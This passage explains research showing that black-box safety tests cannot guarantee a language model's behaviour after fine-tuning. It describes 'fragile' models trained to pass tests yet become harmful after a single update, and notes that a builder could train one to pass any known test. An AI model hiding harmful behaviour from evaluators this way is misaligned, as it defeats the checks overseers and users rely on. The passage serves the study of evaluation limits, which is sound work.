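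The theorem proves that black-box tests of a model can't guarantee its behavior after an update, but it doesn't show that a model that passes them is likely to be fragile. Bakman and colleagues had to train for the effect deliberately, and they leave open whether it ever arises naturally. *LLM Misalignment Can be One Gradient Step Away*, an informal account of the work, describes this as unlikely in benign training. The theorem's models also behave identically before the update, while the language models don't match exactly, so a thorough enough test might distinguish a fragile one from a robust one. However, someone building a fragile model could train it to pass any test they knew about.

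For misuse, the practical risk is a model from an untrusted source. A company could download the model, find it safe in testing, and then make it harmful by fine-tuning it on its own customer service records. Testing again after each update would catch this, if the test is good enough and comes before release. For misalignment, the result means that a developer's claim about how a model will behave in the situations it meets has to cover the training it will undergo. White-box access lets a tester try an update in advance, but the tester still has to choose the data. A tester who tried only the mathematics problems would have found the fragile Llama model almost as safe after fine-tuning as before.
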